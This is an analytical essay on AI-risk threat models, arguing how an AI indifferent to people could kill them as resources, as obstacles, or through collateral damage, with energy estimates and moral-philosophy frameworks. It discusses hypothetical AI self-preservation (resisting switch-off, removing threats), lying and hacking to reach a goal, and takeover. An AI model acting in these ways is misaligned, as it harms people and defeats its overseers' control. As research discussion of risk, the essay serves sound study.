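# Resource, obstacle and collateral damage: three ways an indifferent AI could kill people

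## Why indifference might be enough to kill

An indifferent AI is one whose final goals give no weight to whether people live or die. Since the late 2000s, several writers on AI risk have argued that such an AI, if powerful enough, would still kill people, possibly everyone, while pursuing its goals. Agar (2016), a philosopher who argues in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* that the danger is slight, illustrates the idea by noting that people who spray ants on a kitchen bench probably do not hate them.

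An indifferent AI could kill people in three ways. It could use their bodies, or the things they live on, as resources. It could kill them as obstacles because they threaten its plans. It could also kill them as collateral damage, through by-products of its activity such as heat or pollution, even though it has no use for them or anything they have.

### Zero weight on people

Suppose an AI ranks outcomes by U = G + wP, where G is the amount of whatever it pursues (theorems, paperclips, money), P is the number of people alive, and w is the weight it gives them. A hostile AI has a negative w and would give up some G to have fewer people alive. An AI that cares slightly about people has a small positive w and would give up some G to keep them alive, though whether it would give up enough depends on how much G that takes. An indifferent AI has a w of exactly zero. The formula is only meant to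 define these terms, and real systems may have nothing like it inside them.

The distinction between indifference and hostility is an old one. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether a future AI would turn out "safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile". He treated "uncaring" as the opposite of "safe" and listed hostility separately.

Indifference in this sense describes an AI's final goals and is a poor guide to its behaviour on a given day. An AI that needs people to run the power stations will look after them for as long as it needs them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. Its makers might arrange things so that helping people is the best way for it to get more digits, and then it would help. If destroying humanity would later yield more digits, and the machine were in a position to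 do it, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". Good conduct by an AI that depends on people is therefore weak evidence about what it would do once it stopped depending on them.

### Wanting one thing for the sake of another

An instrumental goal is something an agent wants only because it helps achieve its final goals. Bostrom's example is filing a tax return. Nearly everybody does this without having any drive to do it, because not filing leads to trouble that gets in the way of everything else they want.

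Suppose an AI wants only to prove theorems. If it proves r theorems per computer per day and has c computers for T days, it proves r × c × T theorems in total. Acquiring more computers raises c, and so does getting more electricity to run them. If somebody switches the machine off tomorrow, T falls to one. A plan that keeps it running therefore yields more theorems than an otherwise identical plan that does not, and the AI can work this out without any fear of death or love of property. The formula doesn't mention people, but they affect c and T because they own the computers, draw on the same electricity and can reach the switch.

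Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, by the AI-risk writer Holden Karnofsky, uses "aim" instead of "want", which is a loaded word for a machine. Deep Blue, the chess computer, aimed for checkmate in the minimal sense that it worked out where each move might lead and favoured moves that fitted into a plan ending in checkmate. Karnofsky then imagines an assistant with a web browser, access to a bank account and the instruction to buy a great television at a great price. Lying to a seller or breaking into a shop's computers would be further possible steps towards that aim, and the assistant could choose them without emotion, as Deep Blue chose its moves.

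Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five such intermediate goals: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, getting smarter, getting better technology, and acquiring resources.

A modest final goal gives less protection than one might hope. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips can make them and then use every other resource it can get to check and recheck the count. Bostrom notes that this assumes the agent gives up nothing it cares about by continuing to act. If continuing has a downside, the agent stops once that downside outweighs the confidence gained from another check. He also allows that an agent without easy ways to gather resources may not find them worth the effort, and that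 rivals complicate the picture in ways nobody yet understands well. The thesis is a claim about tendencies, and it is strongest for an agent with mature technology and no competitors.

### From atoms to "overdetermined"

The best-known statement of the idea comes from Yudkowsky (2008), *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*. The AI neither hates you nor loves you, he wrote, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". This is purely a resource argument, and it assumes the AI already has overwhelming power. People usually quote the line without that context, as Agar does. Just before it, Yudkowsky supposes that the AI has molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule, and can rearrange all the matter in the solar system with nobody able to oppose it. Under those assumptions, it is hardly surprising that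 people survive only if the AI chooses its arrangement with them in mind.

Omohundro (2008) gave a more detailed version of the argument the same year, in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that, unless its builders took special care, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and gather resources "without regard for anyone else's safety". A later piece on his website, Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), adds that a chess robot would buy computing time, chess books and tutors. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, condensed the self-protection half of the argument. A machine that is off plays no chess, so a machine with the goal of good chess should try to stay on. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew followed this without trouble, while adults in his audiences stood up red in the face to dispute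 it.

They might more usefully have disputed an earlier step in the argument, the claim that an AI would pursue a fixed goal single-mindedly. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture from March 2008, supports this claim with an argument from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and burn fuel for nothing. An agent avoids every such waste only if it behaves as though it were maximising the expected value of a single utility function, a score for how good each outcome is. A self-improving AI would notice such waste in its own behaviour and eliminate it, and Omohundro concludes that nearly all sufficiently powerful systems end up in roughly this form, whatever their builders made them from.

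Bostrom accepts much of the picture but doubts this step in its strong form. An agent that never expects to meet anyone clever enough to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them. A mind with a jumble of half-consistent preferences might well have one about people, and then w is not zero.

Critics have also read Omohundro as claiming more than he did. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post by Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, takes his thesis to be that for such systems the goal always justifies the means. But Omohundro's definition of a drive, as Bostrom quotes it, is a tendency that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", which describes a default. The chess robot example doesn't show whether engineers can reliably counteract that tendency in something cleverer than themselves.

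Bostrom's own contribution to the history begins in a footnote to his 2012 paper. In the main text, he says that the pi calculator would have reason to gather unlimited physical resources and, where it could, to eliminate threats to itself. The footnote adds that human beings "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources". Two years later he moved the remark into the body of his book *Superintelligence* (p. 116, quoted by Agar). It covers both the resource route and the obstacle route, but Bostrom is certain only that people are resources. That certainty doesn't establish much by itself, because whether anyone collects a particular resource, such as a bucket of seawater, depends on what else is available.

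Yudkowsky's later wording partly answers this point. His list of propositions, which the economist Bryan Caplan answered one by one in Caplan (2016), treats leaving people alive as an opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of their atoms. An indifferent AI places no value on people's survival, so even a very small opportunity cost is enough reason not to leave them alive. The first proposition holds, among other things, that intelligence can be directed toward any compact goal and that AIs are not automatically nice. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but found the rest of the proposition too full of jargon to say whether he agreed.

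The fullest short statement of the argument is Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, wrote the post for people who suspect that an AI with no interest in humanity would leave people alone. He argues that the AI could use the energy in living things and the sun (the resource argument), and that people who have built one superintelligence could build a rival to it (the obstacle argument). He calls the outcome "overdetermined" because he thinks either reason would be enough to kill people.

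If each argument is sufficient on its own, refuting one still leaves the other to establish the conclusion. But the two are less independent than they look, because both assume that the AI doesn't care about people at all. If it cares about them a little, and if sparing them and guarding against a rival both take few resources, then both arguments fail for the same reason.

### The conditions on the argument

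Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, raised roughly this objection in the comments. He argued that the resources at stake are such a small share of what a powerful AI could reach that even tiny preferences about humanity, kind or unkind, would decide the outcome. He thought it possible that an AI which literally does not care would kill people for resources, but less likely than three other ways in which a takeover could turn deadly. Soares answered that the post was not about that. He added a clarification at the top and acknowledged, "for the third time, with some exasperation", that the point about indifference "is not enough to carry the argument that we'll likely all die from AI". That argument also needs the premise that AI is unlikely to care about people at all, which Soares believes but says the post does not argue for. *Its Favorite Things*, a web page accompanying his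 2025 book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, does argue that AI is unlikely to care about people even a small amount.

The argument is that an indifferent AI with great power would kill people, and someone can accept every step of it while thinking indifferent AI improbable. Agar comes close to this position. He objects that Bostrom's thought experiments show only that *if* a superintelligence forms the goal of sending humanity extinct, there will be little anyone can do, and that they give no reason to expect a superintelligence with such a goal. He is right that the claim is conditional, but his condition is stricter than it needs to be, because on the collateral route the AI forms no goal concerning people, not even an instrumental one. He is optimistic because he thinks machines will gradually acquire the ability to act in the world, and the first ones to be really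 good at it will probably be friendly. If that is true, w is positive, but this doesn't affect the inference that people would die if w were zero.

An AI's goals don't give it the power to achieve them, so power is a separate condition, and one that is easy to overlook. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, sets out the book's argument premise by premise and includes a separate premise that the AI has the means to bring everything on Earth, including people, under its control. A commenter under Soares's post suggested that the first AI to try to wipe out humanity may well lack the capacity and fail.

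AI takeover usually means that misaligned AI systems, ones whose goals differ from what their developers intended, gain effectively all power against those developers' intentions. Takeover need not kill anyone, but it might cause extinction, in which no human survives, or mass death, in which a large share of people die and some survive. Popular accounts tend to blur the distinction between extinction and mass death. In *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, Miles describes Bostrom as worried about AI killing "all or many humans", which covers both.

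Ryan Greenblatt, also commenting on Soares, estimated the chances of near-total death and extinction separately. He first guessed that a takeover by misaligned AI would have a 50% chance of killing more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance of killing everyone, which makes extinction about one in three. He later lowered his estimates to perhaps 40% for the death of more than half of humanity and 20% for more than 99%. He called the original estimates extremely rough. They cover takeovers by all kinds of misaligned AI, including ones that care a little about people, so they do not measure how deadly indifference is. The two outcomes still differ greatly, because killing 99% of the roughly eight billion people alive would leave eighty million survivors.

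Unlike a hostile AI, an indifferent one would have no interest in hunting down the last survivors as an end in itself. People on a remote island would die only if the AI's use of the planet reached them too, or if it still considered them a danger.

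## How to tell the three routes apart

A famine kills people in the same way whether an AI took the fields for its own use, set out to get rid of the farmers, or poisoned the soil while doing something else. The routes differ in the AI's reason for acting. One way to identify that reason is to imagine changing a single fact about people and ask whether the AI would still have done the thing that killed them.

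### Three tests

- The usefulness test: would the AI still do it if people's bodies and habitat were useless to it? Habitat here means the land, air, water, temperature, food and sunlight that people need to live.
- The threat test: would the AI still do it if people could neither resist nor build a rival?
- The absence test: would the AI still do it if no people existed at all?

| What the AI does | Still does it if bodies and habitat are useless? | Still does it if people are no threat? | Still does it if no people exist? |
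|---|---|---|---|
| Consumes bodies | No | Yes | No |
| Consumes habitat | No | Yes | Yes |
| Removes a threat | Yes | No | No |
| Causes by-product harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An AI that breaks bodies down for their carbon would stop if it had no use for carbon, and it couldn't start if there were no bodies. An AI that kills engineers because they might build a competitor would leave them alone if they couldn't build one. A factory whose waste heat makes a city unliveable would run the same way if the city were empty.

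No two rows match, so the tests separate all four cases. Another pattern, yes-yes-no, describes a hostile AI, which kills people who are neither useful nor dangerous to it and has nothing to do where there are no people.

The absence test should be applied as if people vanished just before the act, while everything they built stayed in place and any work they were doing for the AI carried on. Imagining that people had never existed would also remove the farmland, the power stations and the AI itself.

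The point about work matters because an act can depend on someone's presence for an incidental reason. *The Scope of the Means Principle*, a paper on Jonathan Quong's book *The Morality of Defensive Force* (2020), describes such a case from the philosopher Ketan Ramakrishnan. Waldo has enough medicine for either Archibald or five other patients. He treats the five, whom he can reach only because Archibald's legs are holding their door open. Quong decides whether one person uses another as a means by asking whether the act could have succeeded without that person and their rightful property. Waldo's act could not have, yet it seems wrong to say that he used Archibald. Quong replies that Waldo only fails to save Archibald, who had no right to the medicine. The paper argues that this reply is inadequate and that separating such cases requires a finer test than whether the act depended on the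 person. Similarly, if a polluting factory's human staff vanish, the factory stops. The absence test would then give "no" even though the harm is plainly a by-product, unless the work carries on without them.

The answers also depend on which act one asks about. Suppose an AI wants a valley for a reservoir and kills the villagers there. If the valley were empty, the AI would still build the reservoir, but it would have no village to clear. The useful question is about the reservoir, since clearing the village is only a step towards building it. The villagers are in the way but pose no threat, and they die because the AI wants the land they live on.

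### Where habitat belongs

Consuming habitat could reasonably count as either the resource route or the collateral route. Like consuming bodies, it stops if the AI has no use for what it is taking. But as with pollution, the AI has no plans for the people concerned and would do the same if they weren't there.

An AI taking over farmland for its machinery fits the resource route better than collateral damage, because the AI and the people want the same land. An AI could filter a factory's smoke and still have everything the factory makes, minus the resources spent on the filter, but it can't fill an acre with machinery and leave that acre under wheat.

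Quong's test partly supports this grouping. Because it covers a person's rightful property as well as their body, taking a farmer's field counts as using the farmer. But the test depends on who owns what. *The Scope of the Means Principle* illustrates this with two of his examples, in which Albert and Betty are drowning. In the first, it seems permissible for Albert to take a piece of driftwood he reaches first, though Betty drowns. In the second, it seems wrong for him to take a life jacket that Betty owns. An AI that seizes farmland resembles Albert taking the life jacket, while one that takes the sunlight falling on the open ocean is closer to Albert taking the driftwood. The difference may matter morally, but it doesn't help predict what an indifferent AI would do, because the AI has a use for what it takes in both cases. Habitat therefore counts as a resource whether or not anyone owns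 it.

Some cases are still hard to classify. An AI that pumps a river through its cooling system is using the river, and would leave it alone if the water couldn't carry heat away, whereas an AI whose machinery happens to warm a nearby river isn't using it. In both cases, the river might become too hot for fish, and the people who eat them would lose that food.

### Using people, removing them, and harming them in passing

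Moral philosophers have long sorted harms in a similar way. Under the doctrine of double effect, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even where causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. The usual example contrasts a terror bomber, who kills civilians to break the enemy's will, with a tactical bomber, who attacks a military target and expects civilians nearby to die.

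Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, distinguished such cases differently. In what he called direct agency, people are harmed at least partly because the agent deliberately involves them in something, and their involvement itself serves the agent's purpose. In indirect agency, the agent either intends no such involvement or intends an involvement that doesn't contribute to the harm. Quinn divided direct agency into opportunistic agency, in which the agent benefits from the victims' presence, as the terror bomber does, and eliminative agency, in which the agent removes victims who present a difficulty.

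Consuming people's bodies is opportunistic, removing people as a threat is eliminative, and harming them as a by-product is indirect. If people vanished beforehand, an AI that wanted their bodies would be worse off, one that saw them as a threat would be better off, and one that was merely polluting their air would be unaffected.

Habitat loss fits Quinn's categories less well. An AI that takes over a field intends nothing for the farmer, so under Quinn's definition habitat loss counts as indirect agency, as pollution does. Quinn asks whether the plan involves the victims themselves. That may well be the right question for judging the act, but it is less useful for predicting when the act will happen, which depends on whether the AI wants the field. Quinn's eliminative category is also broader than the obstacle route, since it can include the villagers in the valley, who are in the way but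 pose no threat.

Quinn's definition and the three tests also differ on accidents. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) point out in *Quinn on Double Effect* that the definition doesn't require the agent to foresee the harm. In their example, Jack wants to ask Mary out in the library without Sam there, so he sends Sam to a coffeehouse with a made-up story, and a drunk driver kills Sam on the way. Jack's conduct counts as harmful direct agency because he involved Sam in something for his own purposes and Sam died as a result, even though Jack had no idea this would happen. Similarly, if an AI sends a repair crew to a plant where an unknown fault kills them, Quinn's definition would make the deaths opportunistic, whereas the three tests make them by-product harm, because the AI would have wanted the repair done whoever or whatever did it. *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014) keeps Quinn's division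 and adds the condition that the agent foresees the harm.

### Sorting by intent to kill

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort scenarios in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans. Their decision tree first separates unintentional scenarios, in which no intent to kill lay behind the deaths, from intentional ones. It then divides the intentional scenarios by who had the intent: states, other institutions, individuals, or the AI itself. A scenario goes into the earliest of these five categories that fits. It counts as intentional even if the intent was to kill only some people, provided that almost everybody dies as a result. Critch and Tsimerman compare this to transferred intent in homicide law, under which a mass killing that results from one intended murder also counts as murder.

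For an indifferent AI, this arrangement doesn't match the three routes. The unintentional category combines habitat loss with by-product harm, and Critch and Tsimerman's own story for it includes both. The story also includes the obstacle route, since machines kill violent protesters "as pests". The rule about transferred intent doesn't reclassify the story, because most people in it die of starvation and other side effects of the machine economy, and killing the protesters didn't cause those deaths. The category for intent by the AI combines the consumption of bodies with the removal of threats, and would also include a hostile AI. The resource route is therefore split, with the consumption of bodies classed as intended by the AI and habitat loss as unintentional.

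The tree suits its purpose of identifying who, if anyone, would be primarily responsible, but it is less suited to identifying the AI's motives. Those motives may not affect the result, because a scenario that began with a government's intent to kill is classified under states.

The tree's opening question also has a difficulty. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (McMahan, 1994) describes a narrow conception of intention, on which agents intend as a means only what they believe is strictly necessary for their end. Very few ends strictly require anyone to die. Jonathan Bennett argued that even the terror bomber only needs the civilians to seem dead until the enemy surrenders.

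On the narrow conception of intention, every death an indifferent AI causes could count as unintentional, including deaths on the resource and obstacle routes. If the AI takes people apart for their atoms, its goal is to get the atoms, and that goal would still be met if the people somehow survived. If it kills people to remove a threat, it needs them only to be unable to interfere, and locking them up might be enough.

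Most people will find that absurd, as Philippa Foot did in a case that Fischer and colleagues quote. A man is stuck in the mouth of a cave with water rising behind him, and his trapped companions use dynamite to get him out. They then say they did not mean to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. Foot thought defenders of double effect would rightly reject this excuse, but would struggle to say how close an effect must be to the agent's aim to count as intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear resolution has emerged.

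The same entry describes research by Joshua Knobe in which people were more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapproved of the result. If that carries over to AI, people asked whether a machine "intended" a famine will partly be reporting how bad they think the famine is. The three counterfactual tests avoid this problem because they require judging only what the AI would have done in a slightly different world, not whether it intended a death.

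### Harm the AI foresees and disregards

Collateral deaths come in two kinds. In unforeseen harm, the AI does not predict that its activity will kill anyone. In foreseen but disregarded harm, it predicts deaths but carries on because they have no weight in its choice. Both kinds get three yeses in the table, so the tests do not distinguish between them.

The more capable an indifferent AI is, the more likely it is that a collateral death it causes was foreseen and disregarded. Suppose 100 projects would each kill people as a side effect, and an AI can foresee half of those side effects. If it cares enough about people, it abandons the 50 projects it knows to be deadly and unwittingly goes ahead with the other 50, while an indifferent AI goes ahead with all 100. If the AI could foresee 99 of the side effects, a caring one would go ahead with only one deadly project. An indifferent one would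 still go ahead with all 100, knowing that 99 of them would kill people.

These numbers are invented, and they leave some things out. An AI that still needs people, or fears how they will react, has instrumental reasons to avoid killing them. A more capable AI would probably take on more projects, some with effects that even it can't predict. Predicting also takes effort, so an AI with no interest in people might never work out what its smoke does to them. This is less likely if the AI already models people closely as workers, customers or possible opponents, since it would be hard to do that well without noticing that they were about to die.

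The tactical bomber is an imperfect comparison for disregarded harm because an indifferent AI would take no steps to limit the harm for people's sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that plausible versions of double effect require agents to minimise the harm they foresee and look for less harmful alternatives. Michael Walzer adds that they must accept extra risk or give up some benefit to do so.

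### Farmland under solar panels

Suppose an AI wants more electricity and covers a region's farmland with solar panels, and the people who lived on the crops starve.

The AI would not install the panels if the land and sunlight were useless to it. It would still install them if the people were harmless, perhaps a little sooner because it would not need to guard the panels. It would also install them if the people vanished and left their fields behind. The answers no, yes and yes match the pattern for consuming habitat, so the deaths belong to the resource route.

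The other schemes give different answers. Under Quong's test, the AI uses the farmers, assuming they own the fields. Under Quinn's definition, this is a case of indirect agency, because the AI has no role in mind for the farmers. On Critch and Tsimerman's tree, the deaths are unintentional but foreseen, since an AI that can plan a regional power grid almost certainly knows that wheat needs light.

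Small changes to the story move it to another route. If the panels are in a desert, and their dark surface shifts the rainfall so that crops fail hundreds of miles away, the deaths are by-product harm. All three answers are yes, because the AI wanted neither the crops nor the rain that fed them. If instead the electricity alone wouldn't justify building the panels, and the AI covers the fields because they feed an army that opposes it, the deaths belong to the obstacle route. The AI would cover the fields even if the land were useless to it, but not if the army were harmless or absent.

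Someone who saw only the panels and the famine could not tell the army version from the original. *The Scope of the Means Principle* has a similar case involving humans. Billy is sliding on ice into the path of a runaway trolley, and Sarah could grab him but would lose her arm. In one version, she holds back to keep her arm. In the other, she is willing to lose it, but holds back because she sees that Billy's body will stop the trolley before it hits five people further along. She acts the same way in both, so telling them apart requires knowing her thinking, or what she would have done if the five had not been there. The same is true of an AI, so the tests are easier to apply to a written scenario, where the author can supply such facts, than to a real system.

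### When either reason would have been enough

The tests can mislead when an AI has more than one reason to act. Suppose the farmland is worth 6 units to the AI as a site for panels, and starving the army is worth another 5. If the AI gives up 4 units to cover the fields, either reason alone would be enough for it to do so.

If the land were useless, the AI would still cover it to starve the army, because 5 is more than 4. If the army were harmless, the AI would still cover the land for the electricity, because 6 is more than 4. It would also cover the land if there were no people. The answer is yes in all three cases, which is the pattern for by-product harm, even though the AI has two strong reasons to cover the land and one of them is to starve people.

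The tests produce a different error when an AI has two reasons to kill people and either would be enough. If it would consume their bodies for the atoms and would also kill them as a threat, the answers are yes, yes and no, which is also the pattern for a hostile AI. Nate Soares's claim that human deaths would be "overdetermined" describes a situation of this kind, so anyone who applied the tests one at a time to the AI he has in mind could mistake indifference for malice.

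Making both changes at once corrects these errors. If the land is useless and the army is harmless, the AI gains nothing by covering the fields and loses 4, so it stops. A factory that was killing people only through its waste heat would keep running after both changes, and a hostile AI would keep killing.

The double test shows that the two reasons together account for the deaths, but it can't assign the deaths to one of them. When covering the fields costs 4, either reason alone is enough for the AI to do it, so the people who live on the crops survive only if both reasons are removed. If it cost 8, the AI would need both reasons, and removing either one would save them.

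## Killing by using up bodies, land and sunlight

An AI would kill people by taking resources only if more matter or energy would help it achieve a goal, it had the means to get them, it would gain more than it used up in getting them, and it gave no weight to the people who would die as a result.

An AI could meet the first condition even though software has no obvious use for soil or rock, because its goals may require things made from them. *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of pit mines. Humans evolved above ground and have few drives concerned with anything a hundred metres below it, but they dig enormous holes because they want things made of metal. The theorem-proving AI has the same indirect interest in copper, because computers need wiring. A goal that the AI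 could finish might be an exception.

Using people's bodies would be harder for an AI than using their habitat, because it would require technology that doesn't exist, while covering a wheat field with solar panels requires only lorries and a work crew. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says that people haven't taken cows apart for spare parts largely because nobody can yet reassemble the parts into something more useful than a cow. He expects an AI that could do this with people to take them apart instead of trading with them. One sceptical commenter called the kind of nanotechnology involved "pipedreams".

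Soares argues that an AI would have reason to harvest the biosphere, everything alive on Earth, if it holds more energy than harvesting it takes. A common objection is that the biosphere holds very little energy compared with the sun. Soares replies that an AI doesn't have to choose between them, because "it can just harvest both".

This is correct for an AI with as many machines as it can use, but an AI that is short of machines has to choose the best job for each one. Suppose a robot can gather 100 units of energy a day from brushwood, using 20 units to do so, or 1,000 units by building solar panels. Brushwood passes Soares's test because it yields a net 80 units, but the robot should still build panels. A commenter on the post made this point about Antarctica, where burning the local biosphere might take too much "legwork" for an AI with only so many "arms". Another replied that an AI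 short of arms would build more of them. That seems right in the long run. Once there are enough robots to do all the better jobs, the next robot might as well collect brushwood, and Soares's test is then correct.

### What bodies and forests would yield

An average person, counting children, carries very roughly 10 kilograms of fat and 8 of protein. At the usual food values of 37 and 17 million joules per kilogram, these contain about 500 million joules, as much as fifteen litres of petrol. Eight billion people together hold about 4 × 10¹⁸ joules.

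*Assessing the calorific significance of episodes of human cannibalism in the Palaeolithic* calculates how many calories prehistoric cannibals could have got from their victims, using the whole body as the maximum and skeletal muscle alone as the minimum. The estimate of 500 million joules assumes that an AI could use all the fat and protein, so it is near the top of that range.

*Solar-driven water-splitting provides a solution to the energy problem underpinning climate change* gives the sun's average supply to Earth as about 120,000 terawatts, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules every second. The energy in all the human bodies in the world therefore equals about 33 seconds of sunlight, or roughly 25 seconds if the supply includes light that clouds and air reflect back into space.

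The whole biosphere holds far more. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) is a census of all the kingdoms of life, and BioNumbers, a Harvard database, gives its total as about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Dry wood releases about 20 million joules per kilogram and is about half carbon, so it yields about 40 million joules per kilogram of carbon. If all living things yielded the same, burning them would release 2.2 × 10²² joules, equal to about two days of sunlight.

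The census also provides a check on the figure for bodies. According to Caltech Magazine's *Earth in the Balance*, humans make up one nine-thousandth of the planet's biomass. That share of the biosphere's energy equals about 20 seconds of sunlight. The two estimates don't quite agree, partly because fat is a better fuel than wood, but both are under a minute.

Soares thinks burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on a square metre, though he says he is recalling the figure from memory and hasn't calculated it for years. The ratio for the whole planet is only about two, but the census abstract, which the food-research group TABLE reproduces, puts the biomass on land at about a hundred times that in the sea. Land covers 29% of the surface, so the ratio for an average square metre of land is about two divided by 0.29, or seven.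 Plants account for 450 billion tonnes of the carbon, according to BioNumbers' *Total plant biomass on Earth*, and counting only them lowers the ratio to six.

So his figure is somewhat high for land and about five times too high for the planet. It is more accurate if we compare amounts of electricity. A solar panel turns perhaps a fifth of the light into electricity, while a good power station turns about two-fifths of its fuel's energy into electricity, which would double the ratio for land to between twelve and fourteen. The ratio would be much higher for a rainforest and much lower for a desert.

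The energy's value to an AI depends on when the AI gets it. *Solar-driven water-splitting* equates a year of humanity's energy use with about 90 minutes of sunlight. The table uses that rate to convert the energy in bodies, in the biosphere, and in a year's electricity from solar panels covering all the land on Earth into the equivalent duration of sunlight.

| Source of energy | Joules | Equivalent sunlight on the whole Earth | Would supply humanity, at present use, for |
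|---|---|---|---|
| All human bodies | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 33 seconds | 2 days |
| The whole biosphere | 2.2 × 10²² | 2 days | 34 years |
| One year of panels on all land | 2.2 × 10²³ | 3 weeks | 340 years |

The biosphere holds enough fuel to run an economy the size of today's for thirty-four years, but an AI that already collected all of Earth's sunlight would gather the same amount of energy in two days. The biosphere is therefore most useful as fuel when the AI has the fewest machines to gather it. At that stage, the AI could also use coal and gas, which are more concentrated fuels than wood and already have mines and pipelines.

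Soares argues that even a small boost in energy would be worth having for an AI. More energy could speed up its thinking or its space probes, and because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, a faster start would let it reach more of them. Christiano agreed in his comment that harvesting the biosphere would let an AI develop slightly faster, but he called the gain a "rounding error" compared with the time the AI would lose if it kept Earth habitable while it industrialised. An AI that gave people no weight would still take this small gain if it had machines to spare, but the gain is a weak reason to expect anyone to die early on.

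Human bodies are a poor source of energy, even compared with other living things. The AI would have to find, catch and process each person to get less energy than there is in fifteen litres of petrol. Even with no losses, one body used as rocket fuel could lift only about eight kilograms out of Earth's gravity, much less than its own weight.

The atoms in human bodies aren't scarce either. People are mostly water, and the air holds more carbon than all living things do. Yudkowsky's remark that an AI could use a person's atoms for something else is true, but the same atoms are available in enormous quantities from sources that can't flee. Some writers on computing count all the energy in matter, using Einstein's E = mc², and by that measure a kilogram of human body holds as much energy as a kilogram of gravel.

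### The land underneath

One commenter objected to Soares that a square metre of biosphere holds more energy than a day's sunlight only because it has been accumulating that energy for a long time, so burning it can't sustain anything. *Harnessing plant agriculture to mitigate climate change* similarly likens the Earth to a battery that photosynthesis has charged over millennia and people are now running down. Another commenter replied that the AI might as well burn the biosphere for a short-term boost and then put solar panels on the land. By the figures in the table, panels on all the land would deliver the energy of the entire biosphere about every five weeks, so the land is worth far more to the AI than the trees on it.

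*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from If Anyone Builds It, predicts that a rush to build smarter-than-human AI would most likely end with an AI that "consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end". People would die in the process. The prediction is about the planet's resources and doesn't depend on human bodies being worth burning for energy.

People need a lot of land for the amount of energy they get from it. *How does the Earth system generate and maintain thermodynamic disequilibrium* estimates that humanity appropriates about 30 terawatts of plant growth, roughly one four-thousandth of the sunlight reaching Earth. Producing that growth takes fields, pastures and forests across much of the world, because plants turn only a small part of the light they receive into food or fuel. Solar panels on the same land would collect many times more energy than the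 plants do, in a form that machines can use.

An expanding industry could use up the available land in surprisingly few doublings. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts. Solar panels with an efficiency of 20%, covering all the world's land, would produce about 7,000 terawatts. That is 350 times as much, which takes only eight or nine doublings to reach. Two doublings before the end, the panels would cover only a quarter of the land. If the industry doubled every year, most farmland could survive the first six years or so and be gone by the ninth.

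An AI building solar panels would probably start with deserts, which are sunnier than most farmland and have fewer people to object. It might also put panels at sea, or use nuclear power instead. Waste heat might make the planet unliveable before panels covered all the farmland. A shortage of some metal might also stop the AI's growth. But if the AI kept growing and placed no value on crops, it would eventually want the land they grow on, and the people who eat them would starve.

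Losing farmland in this way would cause mass death well before extinction. Some people could live for a while by fishing, herding on land too poor to be useful to the AI, or growing food indoors if they had their own power source.

### Blocked sunlight

Soares also argues that an AI could destroy the biosphere without touching the Earth. He thinks an AI would eventually surround the sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors that captures most or all of its light. The biosphere would then freeze, if the AI hadn't already burned it for fuel.

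Without sunlight, plants would stop growing immediately and the land would freeze within weeks. The oceans would hold their heat for much longer, but their food chains also depend on sunlight. Most people would die of cold or hunger. One commenter suggested that some could survive on geothermal heat, or on batteries supplied by the AI in exchange for work, though the second idea assumes that people could still do work the AI wanted.

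A partial sphere would be enough. A planet's temperature, measured from absolute zero, varies roughly as the fourth root of the sunlight it absorbs. Earth's average is about 288 kelvin, or 15°C. If a fifth of the sunlight disappeared, the average would settle at about 288 × 0.8^(1/4), or 272 kelvin, which is just below freezing. The last ice age was about six degrees colder than today, and by the same formula an 8% loss of sunlight would produce the same cooling. The formula ignores changes in cloud and ice, and more ice would reflect more light and cool the planet further.

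Commenters on *But why would the AI kill us?* disputed whether enough material exists to build such a thing. One critic called the whole idea "total nonsense". He pointed out that the sun has 12,000 times the surface area of Earth, which is correct, and that mining an asteroid currently costs billions and returns nothing of value. He thought self-replicating mining machines would use up most of the material they mined copying themselves.

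Another commenter calculated in reply that the inner planets, apart from Earth and the Moon, could be melted down and rolled into a metre-thick sheet with about ten times the surface area of the sun. That estimate is too low. Mercury, Venus and Mars have a combined mass of about 5.8 × 10²⁴ kilograms, and at their average density a metre-thick sheet would cover the sun about 180 times over. A shell with that area would still be close enough to the sun to melt most rock, so a working design would need thinner collectors further out.

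Mercury alone could supply enough material for the collectors. Its mass, spread over a sphere with the radius of its orbit, comes to nearly eight kilograms per square metre, about the weight of ordinary window glass. So the critic seems to be wrong about the quantity of material. His doubts about whether anyone could mine it and turn it into working collectors are much harder to settle, since nobody has mined any planet other than Earth.

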